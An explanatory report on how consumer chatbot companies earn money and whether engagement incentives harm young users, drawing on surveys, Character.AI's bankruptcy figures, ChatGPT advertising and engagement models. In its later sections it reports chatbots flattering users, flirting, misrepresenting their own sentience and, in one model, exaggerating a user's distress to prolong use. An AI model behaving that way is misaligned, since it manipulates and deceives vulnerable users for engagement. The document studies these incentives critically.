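# Commercial incentives and the wellbeing of young people who use consumer AI

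## The products, their young users and the terms of the question

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Character.AI offer chatbots to the public, and many of their users are under 25. Does the way these companies earn money lead them to make products that work against those users' interests? Legislators took up the question after several teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide, but it also applies to everyday use of products that work as intended.

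The argument that commercial incentives harm young users rests on a chain of causes and effects. A company needs revenue, so its managers choose a measure they expect to rise with revenue, such as the share of users who come back each week. Engineers train the model and design the app to raise that measure. Young users then spend more time with the chatbot, grow attached to it and give less time and attention to friends and family, and their wellbeing falls.

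Any of these links may be weak. The company pays for the computing power behind every reply, so long conversations may lose money. People may return to a model that pleases them without becoming attached to it. A teenager's time with a chatbot may replace watching videos rather than time with friends, and a lonely teenager may feel better for it. If one link fails, the argument from revenue to harm fails, though a chatbot could still do harm for some other reason, such as poor safety testing.

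Legislators are already acting on the argument, though much of it is unproven. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, reports that 16 US states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. The commission found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across whole populations. It did find a growing number of studies that showed a correlation between chatbot use and such harm, and it recommended legislation, reasoning that waiting also carries risks.

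### Four kinds of product

General-purpose assistants are chatbots that companies sell for many tasks. ChatGPT is the best known, and some people who came to it for homework or work also confide in it. Companion chatbots offer conversation with a persona as the main attraction. On Character.AI, users talk to fictional figures and imitations of celebrities, or create their own characters. Social media companies have put similar characters in apps that teenagers already use, as Meta has done in Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. AI toys, such as FoloToy's talking teddy bear Kumma, put a chatbot into an object for young children.

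JCOTS argues that lawmakers gain little by separating companion chatbots from other chatbots, because the risks come from the underlying language model and from design features that any chatbot can have. That position is reasonable for safety rules, but the distinction is more useful for understanding incentives. A company that sells only conversation has little else to charge for, while one that sells help with essays and spreadsheets can do well even if users' visits are short.

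### How many young people use them, and for what

The best figures come from the United States, where Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Faverio and Sidoti (2025) reported in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* that 59% had used ChatGPT, 20% Meta AI and 9% Character.AI. Use of Character.AI was twice as common in households earning under $75,000 a year (14%) as in richer ones (7%). From the same survey, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation or emotional support.

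The most recent source on young adults is Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Its youngest group is aged 18 to 29, so it includes some people over 25. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Common Sense Media is a US non-profit that rates media for families and campaigns for stricter rules.

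| Age | Survey | Have used a chatbot | Use daily | Personal uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | Common Sense Media | 58% | 17% (any AI) | 29% of AI users have discussed feelings or personal problems |
| 13–15 | Common Sense Media | 71% | 28% (any AI) | 39% of AI users, same question |
| 16–17 | Common Sense Media | 77% | 30% (any AI) | 48% of AI users, same question |
| 13–17 | McClain and colleagues | 64% | about 3 in 10 | 16% casual conversation, 12% emotional support or advice |
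| 18–29 | Pew Research Center | 66% | 31% | 20% emotional support or advice, 7% companionship |

The first row is striking because the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. A later Common Sense Media survey put the figure for 9- to 12-year-olds somewhat lower, at nearly half (summarised in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026).

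In the last column, the two organisations' figures for teenagers seem to differ by a factor of three or more. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. Discussing "feelings or personal problems" is broader than seeking emotional support, and Common Sense Media counted even "less than once a month" as use. Only 13% of the AI users in its survey, or about 11% of all the children surveyed, discussed such things at least weekly.

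The press also cites a still higher figure. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), an earlier Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, found that 72% had used an "AI companion" at least once and that 52% did so a few times a month or more. The 72% cannot be the share who had used products like Character.AI, because the definition that respondents read also covered ChatGPT or Claude "as companions", and because it exceeds the share of teenagers who told Pew a few months later that they had used any chatbot. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large.

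The narrower questions in the same survey are more informative. Robb and Mann found that 33% of teenagers used these products for some kind of social interaction or relationship. This included 18% who practised conversation, 12% who sought emotional or mental health support, 12% who role-played, 9% who treated the chatbot as a friend or best friend, and 8% who had romantic or flirtatious exchanges. The emotional support figure matches Pew's. Roughly one American teenager in ten, then, used these products for companionship in the strong sense in 2025.

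Among adults under 30, 20% get emotional support from chatbots but only 7% use Character.AI, so much of that support probably comes from general-purpose assistants. The teenage figures for Character.AI are out of date because the company ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, according to Common Sense Media's slides for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*.

Parents are a weak check on teenagers' use of chatbots. McClain and colleagues found that only 18% of parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, but 28% did not know whether their teenager used chatbots.

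### Measuring use and measuring wellbeing

Engagement is how much people use a product. Companies measure it in minutes, messages, active days or return visits. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given period. If 1,000 people first open an app on 1 March and 300 of them open it again on 31 March, the app's 30-day retention is 30%.

To find out whether a product change raises such a number, a company runs an A/B test. Software picks, say, 5% of users at random and gives them a new version, perhaps one that sends a message after a day's absence. Everyone else keeps the old version. After a few weeks, analysts compare the two groups, and if a larger share of the first group came back, the company usually releases the change to everyone.

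Wellbeing is harder to count, so researchers mostly rely on questionnaires in which people rate their own lives. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has questions about how often respondents have feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3 by how often it occurred in the past two weeks. Clinicians commonly treat a total of 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression. The WHO-5 has five statements about good mood, energy and interest in life. Researchers often measure life satisfaction with a single question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. All of these measures depend on what people notice and are willing to admit, and none records whether a friendship has weakened.

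Because the scales differ, researchers convert results into standard deviations (SD). The SD describes how widely people's scores spread around the average, and the effect size is

effect = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ SD.

Common Sense Media reports that children who used AI daily rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and children who never used it at 8.5. If we assume, for illustration, a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points, the gap of 0.6 is 0.3 SD. With bell-shaped scores, the average child who never used AI would then be happier than about 62% of daily users. That share would be 54% for a gap of 0.1 SD and 79% for a gap of 0.8 SD, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

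A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority of users. Suppose a chatbot lowers the wellbeing of one user in fifty by a full standard deviation (SD) and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.02 SD, which most studies are too small to detect, but among ten million users, 200,000 are harmed. Court cases and news reports tend to concern users like these, while surveys and experiments mostly describe the average user, so both kinds of evidence can be accurate.

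### What a survey usually cannot show

In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. AI may make children lonely, lonely children may seek out chatbots, or something else may cause both. For example, a girl who has just changed schools may have no friends yet and empty afternoons to fill. Common Sense Media says that one survey cannot show which explanation is right.

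Other answers in the survey fit the idea that some children use AI to make up for contact they lack, which researchers call compensation. Of AI users who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 48% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who did not find it hard at all. Trouble making friends often goes back years, so it is a plausible cause of the chatbot use. This is still a guess, because heavy use could also leave a child out of practice at making friends.

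A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Researchers could recruit 1,000 volunteers, some lonelier than others, and toss a coin to decide whether each one uses a chatbot every day for a month or goes without. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on loneliness, a new school or anything else about the volunteers, the two groups are alike on average before the month begins, including in ways nobody measured. If one group is lonelier at the end by more than chance would explain, the chatbot caused the difference.

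Experiments also have limits. A month is short compared with the years it takes a teenager to learn to handle friendships, volunteers are not typical users, and some participants ignore their instructions. Ethics boards are more cautious about minors, so researchers often recruit adults, whose results may not hold for a 14-year-old. Surveys that follow the same people over time are a useful compromise because they show whether loneliness or chatbot use rose first, but an unmeasured third factor could still have caused both.

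An A/B test is a randomised experiment. If a company running one also gave both groups a questionnaire, it could measure a feature's effect on loneliness as reliably as its effect on retention.

### Why age might matter

The first argument for treating minors differently concerns relationships. Robb and Mann describe adolescence as a critical time for developing identity, social skills and independence, and they worry about AI companions that agree with users instead of challenging them. Developmental psychology offers some evidence for this general view. *Peer Influence on Risk Taking, Risk Preference, and Risky Decision Making* (Gardner and Steinberg, 2005) reports an experiment in which 306 people played a driving game either alone or in groups of three. Players took more risks in groups, and the difference was greater among those aged 13 to 16 and 18 to 22 than among adults aged 24 and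 over. This suggests that the 18th birthday is more a legal boundary than a psychological one, which is a reason to look at young adults as well as minors.

Self-control also takes a long time to mature. Steinberg, Albert and colleagues (2008), in *Age Differences in Sensation Seeking and Impulsivity*, tested 935 people aged 10 to 30 and found that impulsivity fell steadily from the age of 10. Sherman, Payton and colleagues (2016), in *The Power of the Like in Adolescence*, studied approval by showing teenagers photographs in a brain scanner. The teenagers were more likely to "like" a picture that already had many likes, but the study had no adults for comparison.

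None of these three experiments involved a chatbot, so they don't show that teenagers respond to praise from a program as they do to praise from classmates, or that weaker self-control makes a conversation with a chatbot harder to end. JCOTS accordingly says only that minors "may be more susceptible", calls the evidence on minors limited, and notes documented harm among adults too.

The survey evidence on age is mixed. Robb and Mann found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted advice from AI companions quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Common Sense Media found that, among AI users, 25% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 36% of 16- and 17-year-olds reported at least one sign of dependence, such as finding it hard to go a month without AI or feeling that AI understands them better than most people do. The older group also used AI more often, which alone could account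 for the difference.

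## How consumer AI companies earn money and when longer use pays

A longer conversation adds profit only if it brings in more than the computing behind it costs. For one user over one month,

monthly margin = S + (a − c) × h.

S is the company's income from the user's subscription, a is its advertising income per hour of chat, h is the number of hours the user chats, and c is the compute cost, which is what the company pays for computing per hour of chat. The formula excludes salaries, legal fees and other costs that do not vary with one user's hours.

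A company gains from an extra hour of use if the ads shown in that hour earn more than the computing costs. If they earn less, the company would prefer that the user pay the same subscription and talk less.

### Subscriptions and in-app purchases

Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and sees no ads, and each hour of chat costs the company 4 cents. The company keeps $9.60 if she chats for 10 hours a month, $7.60 if she chats for 60, and nothing if she chats for 250. Under a flat subscription, the company therefore keeps the most money from customers who pay but rarely use the product.

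However, subscribers who rarely use the service tend to cancel. Suppose a subscriber who chats for 20 hours a month has a 10% chance of cancelling each month and so stays for ten months on average, while one who chats for 60 hours has a 5% chance and stays for twenty. The lighter user brings in $9.20 a month, or $92 in total, and the heavier user $7.60 a month, or $152. Heavy use can also turn free users into paying ones. If an hour of free chat loses 2 cents, 20 extra hours cost the company 40 cents, which it recovers on average if those hours raise the user's chance of buying a month's subscription for $10 by four percentage points.

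Both examples assume that extra hours cause people to stay or pay. But people who like a product use it more and keep it longer, so heavy users would be more likely to stay even if the extra hours had no effect. An A/B test that lengthened some users' conversations and tracked renewals could show whether the extra time matters. Frequency may also matter more than length, since someone who opens ChatGPT for five minutes every day may be no more likely to cancel than someone who talks to it all evening. Long conversations therefore increase subscription revenue only if they improve retention.

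In-app purchases are one-off payments inside an app. If a company sells extra messages once a free allowance runs out, it earns more directly from longer use, as long as the price exceeds the compute cost. A company can also sell decorations for a favourite character, which lets it profit from the user's attachment regardless of how many hours they spend in the app.

### Advertising, data and investors

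Advertising ties income most closely to time spent, because each extra minute leaves room for another ad. An extra hour of scrolling costs a social network little compared with what it can earn from ads in that hour, because it stores a video once and sends copies to everyone who scrolls past it. In 2024 Meta had revenue of about $165 billion and a cost of revenue, which includes running its data centres, of about $30 billion, or 18 cents per dollar earned.

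A chatbot must run a new computation for each reply. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that costs rise with every conversation. It also reports that companion apps' mobile revenue reached $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. Because of these costs, a chatbot company that adopts social media's advertising model will not necessarily be as profitable.

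Conversations are also valuable as data, because a company can train its next model on them or use them to choose ads. An extra hour of conversation probably adds little value for either purpose. For example, if a user has already mentioned her love of hiking ten times, an advertiser learns little when she mentions it again.

Investors can make it rational for a company to lose money on every user for years. In August 2025, PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put Character.AI's revenue at about $30 million a year and calculated that a $1 billion valuation would be 33 times revenue, roughly in line with other AI apps. At that multiple, one more subscriber paying $9.99 a month adds almost $4,000 to the company's value on paper, far more than that subscriber's conversations cost. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in February 2025, so the same valuation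 works out to $50 per user, paying or not. Investors who value companies this way reward user growth and retention long before anyone knows whether an hour of chat is profitable.

### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI's finances provide figures for much of the formula, because its chief executive had to describe them under oath when the company went bankrupt. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, after a funding round of $150 million. In January 2024, subscriptions brought in only about $0.6 million a month. That August, Google hired both founders back and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, in a deal that also paid out early shareholders. Google was buying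 engineers and technology rather than the time teenagers spent talking to the chatbot, but the deal shows that investors in a popular chatbot can make money even if the product never makes a profit.

The company that remained had a large audience and high compute costs. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Koebler's reporting for the technology news site 404 Media, puts those costs at $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and about $7 million a month from January to August 2026 ($56.1 million in total). Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month.

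Management tried to change every term in the formula. To lower c, it moved to cheaper processors and adapted freely available models instead of building its own from scratch. To raise a, it introduced advertising in mid-2025, and to raise S it spent more on marketing and added in-app purchases in early 2026. It also cut h by tightening limits on free use. Some months before the bankruptcy, 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* described users in revolt over these limits, frequent ads and a blander model. The limits suggest that the company did not profit from every free hour.

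*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes a declaration that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, filed on 13 October 2026. Adams said the company had about 12 million monthly users. Monthly advertising income had grown from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, when subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million. Together these account for all of that month's $5.3 million in revenue, so in-app purchases either brought in very little or are counted in one of the two figures.

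| Item | Per month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, August 2026 | $2.8m | $0.23 |
| Advertising, August 2026 | $2.5m | $0.21 |
| All revenue, August 2026 | $5.3m | $0.44 |
| Compute, average for January–August 2026 | $7.0m | $0.58 |
| Salaries and benefits, average for January–August 2026 | $2.5m | $0.21 |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | $8–9m | $0.67–0.75 |

The average user brought in 44 cents a month and cost 58 cents in computing alone. The company also blamed legal costs and wary investors, but Koebler reports that it admitted the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. The table supports this, since computing and salaries together cost $9.5 million a month.

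Adams also told the court that active users average about 120 minutes a day on the app. This figure more plausibly describes the days when people open the app than every day of the month. If we assume that the average monthly user opens it on ten days a month, the 12 million monthly users chat for a total of 240 million hours a month. An hour then costs about 3 cents in compute and earns about 1 cent from ads. If they all chatted for 120 minutes every day, the total would be 720 million hours, and an hour would cost about 1 cent in compute.

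Advertising covered about 36% of the cost of computing whichever total is right, because the number of hours cancels out. The average hour of chat lost money unless it led to a subscription. An extra hour may cost less than the average one, since some of the computing is used for training and a rented processor costs the same when it is idle at night.

Subscribers, unlike free users, brought in more than they cost. At $9.99 each, $2.8 million a month corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of users. At 3 cents an hour, a subscriber would have to chat for more than eleven hours a day to use up her fee, unless voice calls and other premium features cost much more than text. The money left over from each subscriber could cover the losses on about 25 free users, but there were about 42 free users for every subscriber. The company therefore had a strong reason to turn free users into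 subscribers, and it could afford to let those subscribers talk for as long as they liked.

These incentives can change quickly. Advertising income would have to rise to 2.8 times its August level to cover the whole compute bill, but it had grown fivefold in the previous 13 months. If computing keeps getting cheaper and ads keep selling, free use will become profitable and the reason for rationing it will disappear. On these figures, Character.AI was moving towards the economics of social media but ran out of time, whereas Koebler's title presents the case as proof that the economics of AI do not work.

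### The bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a US company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would sell the business and would close the app if nobody offered to run it. Disney had already offered $20 million to license some of the technology. It had also hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees, and 18 people remained on the payroll, six of them on the safety team (Rijo, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, 2026).

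Disney's offer left out the app and the users' conversations, so what happened to them depended on other bidders. The states said Character.AI held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). In October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. Rijo found that the company's draft contract for buyers contained none of them (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to a digest of press coverage, *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

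The states were concerned about a stranger owning teenagers' confessions, and about the models trained on those chats. On 18 November the US Trustee, the government official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that the company trains its models on users' conversations, so deleting the chats does not undo what it gained from them. On 20 November the states asked the judge to exclude the most sensitive chats from the sale, along with any models trained on them. They cited earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for instance, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data that its Kurbo programme had collected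 from children under 13.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the app, brand, models and user accounts at the auction in December. Its bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Adults' chat histories will go to the buyer, but Character.ai promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that under-18 users' accounts and associated data will not. The sale still needs the judge's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

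The promise about minors addresses the states' first concern to the extent that the company knows its users' ages. It does less to address the second because the sale includes the models, and Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve those models.

The price also suggests that the conversations were worth little. Even if the buyer had paid only for accounts and chats, $32 million would come to less than $2 per American account. The company had spent about $342 million on computing since the start of 2024. A chat history is an asset, and selling it can harm the person who wrote it, but its resale value gives a company little reason to prolong a conversation.

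### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI has far more users than Character.AI ever had, and on 9 February 2026 it began showing ads to some of them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test with logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans, including Plus at $20 and Pro at $200, have no ads. The company announced an expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

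OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, that each ad will be labelled and kept separate from the answer, and that advertisers will not see conversations. Advertisers receive only totals, such as numbers of views and clicks. OpenAI itself chooses ads based on the topic of the current chat, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to ads, so someone asking about recipes may see an ad for meal kits. Users can turn off this personalisation. Free users can also refuse ads altogether, but they then get fewer daily messages, so the ads in effect pay for the computing behind the extra messages.

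These rules affect which kinds of use earn money. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. An evening-long conversation about a break-up may therefore earn nothing, though it costs money to compute, while a two-minute question about running shoes may earn a good deal. With this kind of advertising, a company gains from frequent visits by people who are about to buy something.

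AI companies have an incentive to prolong conversations, though it is weaker than on social media. A user who confides in ChatGPT probably also asks it about shopping, and her past chats help to match ads to her. In its January statement of advertising principles, OpenAI said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. A company can keep that promise and still optimise for return visits, which are worth more to this kind of advertising.

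How much the ads earn is less clear. Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected the ads to earn "low billions" of dollars in 2026. The forecast came from an unnamed source before the first ad appeared. OpenAI's updates report few dismissed ads and no loss of users' trust but give no revenue figure.

### Meta and Anthropic

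Meta earns money from chatbot conversations without putting ads in them. Since December 2025 it has used what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. It left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first, and it said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to select ads. An hour of chat reveals interests that make later ads more valuable, but it may also replace an hour of scrolling, during which Meta would have shown ads. Long conversations therefore earn Meta more mainly if they bring people back to its apps more often. Meta's rules on advertising to teenagers, announced in 2023, allow ads to be chosen only by age and location, which should keep a 15-year-old's chats from affecting the ads they see.

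By contrast, Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. It argued that advertising would tempt a company to maximise how long people spend and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, and it allows only adults to use Claude. The pledge sets *a* to zero in the formula, so each extra hour a subscriber uses Claude costs Anthropic money. Anthropic still has an incentive to retain subscribers, and it could drop the pledge if its finances worsened, since no law compels it to keep it.

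### Does keeping ads away from minors remove the incentive?

OpenAI shows no ads in accounts whose owners say they are under 18 or whose behaviour leads its software to predict that they are. If a 15-year-old also has no subscription, OpenAI's margin on her is −c × h, so it loses money on every hour she chats. If it cared only about this month's profit, it would want her to chat less.

However, she will turn 18 in three years. If she costs 58 cents a month in computing, as the average Character.AI user did, three years of free chat would cost about $21, though OpenAI's cost may well be different. A year of Plus costs $240. OpenAI would therefore recover the cost of the free chat if it led 9 in 100 such users to buy a year of Plus that they would not otherwise have bought, leaving aside the cost of serving those subscribers. With Go, at $96 a year, it would take 22 in 100. Those who never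 subscribed could start seeing ads on their 18th birthday.

The prospect of future customers gives a company reason to attract and keep teenagers, but only a weak reason to keep them talking late into the night. Switching to another chatbot is easy, and teenagers' habits may not last, so a company cannot be sure of recouping its investment. Even if they do last, the habit that carries over into adulthood is opening ChatGPT, which homework alone could establish.

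Teenagers also use the same product as adults. If OpenAI finds that a warmer tone or a well-timed notification brings paying adults back, and releases the change to everyone, a 15-year-old gets it too, even though nobody designed it to make money from her. Preventing this would require a separate version for minors that its developers judge by different measures. Excluding minors from ads would not change the tone or notifications they get.

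The exclusion also depends on knowing who is under 18. Many children below the official minimum age already use chatbots, which suggests that a stated birthday is weak evidence of age. Predicting age from behaviour will also miss some teenagers, who will then see ads like any adult on the same plan. The exclusion does not cover young adults, so an 18-year-old student on the free plan can be shown ads even if she confides in ChatGPT as a younger teenager might.

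## Why a rise in use need not mean a gain for the user

Companies profit from return visits and sometimes from longer conversations. Whether that is bad for users depends on why they come back and why they stay. Economists usually start by assuming that people choose what benefits them, so their choices show what they value. They call this idea revealed preference. If it holds for chatbots, companies that make money from use do so by benefiting their users.

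There is a strong case for treating a rise in use as a gain for the user. A 17-year-old who talks to a chatbot for an hour could have watched videos, phoned a friend or gone to bed. She knows what those alternatives were worth to her that evening, and no researcher or regulator does. She can close the app at any moment, and after months of use she knows how she tends to feel afterwards. In a questionnaire she may write what she thinks she ought to feel, whereas she really did give up other things to spend that hour with the chatbot. Even a strong habit doesn't refute the argument. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that a person who foresees how today's consumption will increase tomorrow's craving may still choose to start, because the pleasure is worth it. Anyone who believes that users are making a mistake therefore has to explain where the mistake occurs.

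### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers how conflicts within users can lead them to use something more without benefiting from it. In its example, a party host notices that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

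Their model treats a person as two decision-makers. The impulsive self responds only to the latest item, such as a video or a reply. If that item appeals to it, the person carries on without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and it takes into account the time it expects to lose to impulse later on. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities describe the session:

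- *v*, the value of each item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- *w*, what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else
- *q*, the span, which is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- *p*, the moreishness, which is the chance that an item pulls the impulsive self on to the next one

On average the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items. After that the user gains nothing more but loses w on every item, until one fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two phases gives

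session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − w)/(1 − q) − p × w/(1 − p).

The company can measure session length but not net benefit. When p is zero and every item has the same value, session length and net benefit rise together, so revealed preference is a reliable guide to benefit. When only p rises, sessions lengthen and every extra item makes the user worse off. A user who expects a net loss stops opening the app.

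Suppose a student opens a chatbot at eleven at night because she has quarrelled with a friend. Each item is one minute of conversation, a minute of sleep is worth 1 unit to her, and a useful minute of conversation is worth 5. She needs ten minutes on average to settle the worry, so q is 0.9. With version A of the chatbot, the conversation then ends. She gains 50 units and loses 10 units of sleep, for a net benefit of 40. Version B helps just as much in the first ten minutes but ends every reply with a question she finds hard to ignore. With p at 30/31, she stays another thirty minutes on average, which costs her 30 more units of sleep and reduces her net benefit to 10.

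Sessions with version B are four times as long and worth a quarter as much. She will still use it tomorrow if it is the only chatbot she knows, because a net benefit of 10 is better than none. If the company stretched the average session to 50 minutes, her net benefit would be zero, and if sessions got any longer, she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

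A chatbot can also lengthen a conversation without exploiting impulse. Version C gives the same help in small portions, so the worry takes forty minutes to settle. Version D also takes forty minutes, but it uses the extra time to help her plan what to say to her friend, which is as useful to her as the first ten minutes.

| Version | Average length | Gain from the conversation | Sleep given up | Net benefit |
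|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: settles the worry and stops | 10 minutes | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B: settles the worry, then is hard to leave | 40 minutes | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| C: spreads the same help over a longer time | 40 minutes | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| D: stays useful throughout | 40 minutes | 200 | 40 | 160 |

If the company tested B, C and D against A, it would see the same rise in minutes each time. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best content available, it either is more moreish, as in B, or has a longer span and a lower value, as in C. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result they could have.

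The platform in this model aims to make its users happy and lengthens their sessions only because it takes length as a sign of happiness. A charity that judged its chatbot by minutes of use could make the same error, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to close the gap between use and benefit to the user.

The model is not based on data, and it leaves out habits that build up over time. It also assumes that the reflective self's view is the one that counts. A defender of revealed preference could reply that the student's wish to keep talking is as much her own as her wish to sleep. That reply is weaker when people say they regret the time they spent or pay for tools to limit it. Economists have measured self-control problems of this kind in social media use.

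Use can also rise without benefiting a user who has perfect self-control. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that can tell a rational user she is in a bad emotional state. Suppose, for example, that she is in a bad state on 30% of evenings and talks to the chatbot only if she thinks the chance that she is in one is at least 60%. Without any message from it, she never talks. The chatbot tells her she is in a bad state on every evening when that is true and on two in seven of the others. She knows it exaggerates, but after each such message the chance is 60%, so she talks on half of all evenings. Her expected benefit is the same as if she never talked, because she loses as much from the needless conversations as she gains from the useful ones.

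### Goodhart's law

In the student's case, minutes were a poor measure from the start. A good measure can also become a poor one because a company pursues it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

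The length of a conversation may track its benefit quite well before anyone tries to increase that length, because people talk longer about things that matter to them. A company might then try 200 versions of its chatbot and keep the one with the longest conversations. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure (length) and the goal (benefit) diverge by a very large amount. If they never diverge by much, the company will probably keep a good version. But if a few versions prolong conversations enormously for reasons unrelated to benefit, it will probably keep one of those. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

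*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes users who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it lasted more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may both write such messages and stay longer. But if romantic messages do prolong conversations, a company that selects for length could end up with a flirtatious chatbot without intending to.

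A correlation can also fail outside the observed range. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this extremal Goodhart. A company might find that users who chat for twenty minutes are more satisfied than those who chat for five, but it can infer little from this about users who chat for six hours.

A short-term measure can also stop predicting a long-term result when a company changes what causes the measure to rise. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities described how companies forecast long-term results from short tests. One participant gave an example of "metric gaming". Suppose that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60 as well. A team that sends everyone a notification every seven days will raise activity on day 7,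 but it has no reason to expect activity on day 60 to rise too.

Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe a bug in Microsoft's search engine Bing that showed some users very poor search results. The bug would have seemed like an improvement to anyone who looked only at queries and revenue per user. Queries rose by more than 10% and revenue by more than 30%, because people searched again and clicked on ads instead of the bad results.

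### What each metric misses

A chatbot company has several measures to choose from, and each can rise for bad reasons as well as good ones.

| Metric | A good reason for a rise | A bad reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | The conversation stays useful for longer | The answer comes slowly, or the user finds it hard to stop |
| Return visits | The last visit helped | The last visit failed, or a notification or habit brings the user back |
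| Thumbs up | The reply was accurate or kind | The reply was flattering |
| Task completed | The user got what she came for | The chatbot did work that she needed to do herself |
| Later satisfaction | She still thinks the time was well spent | She has not noticed a harm, or has come to see it as normal |

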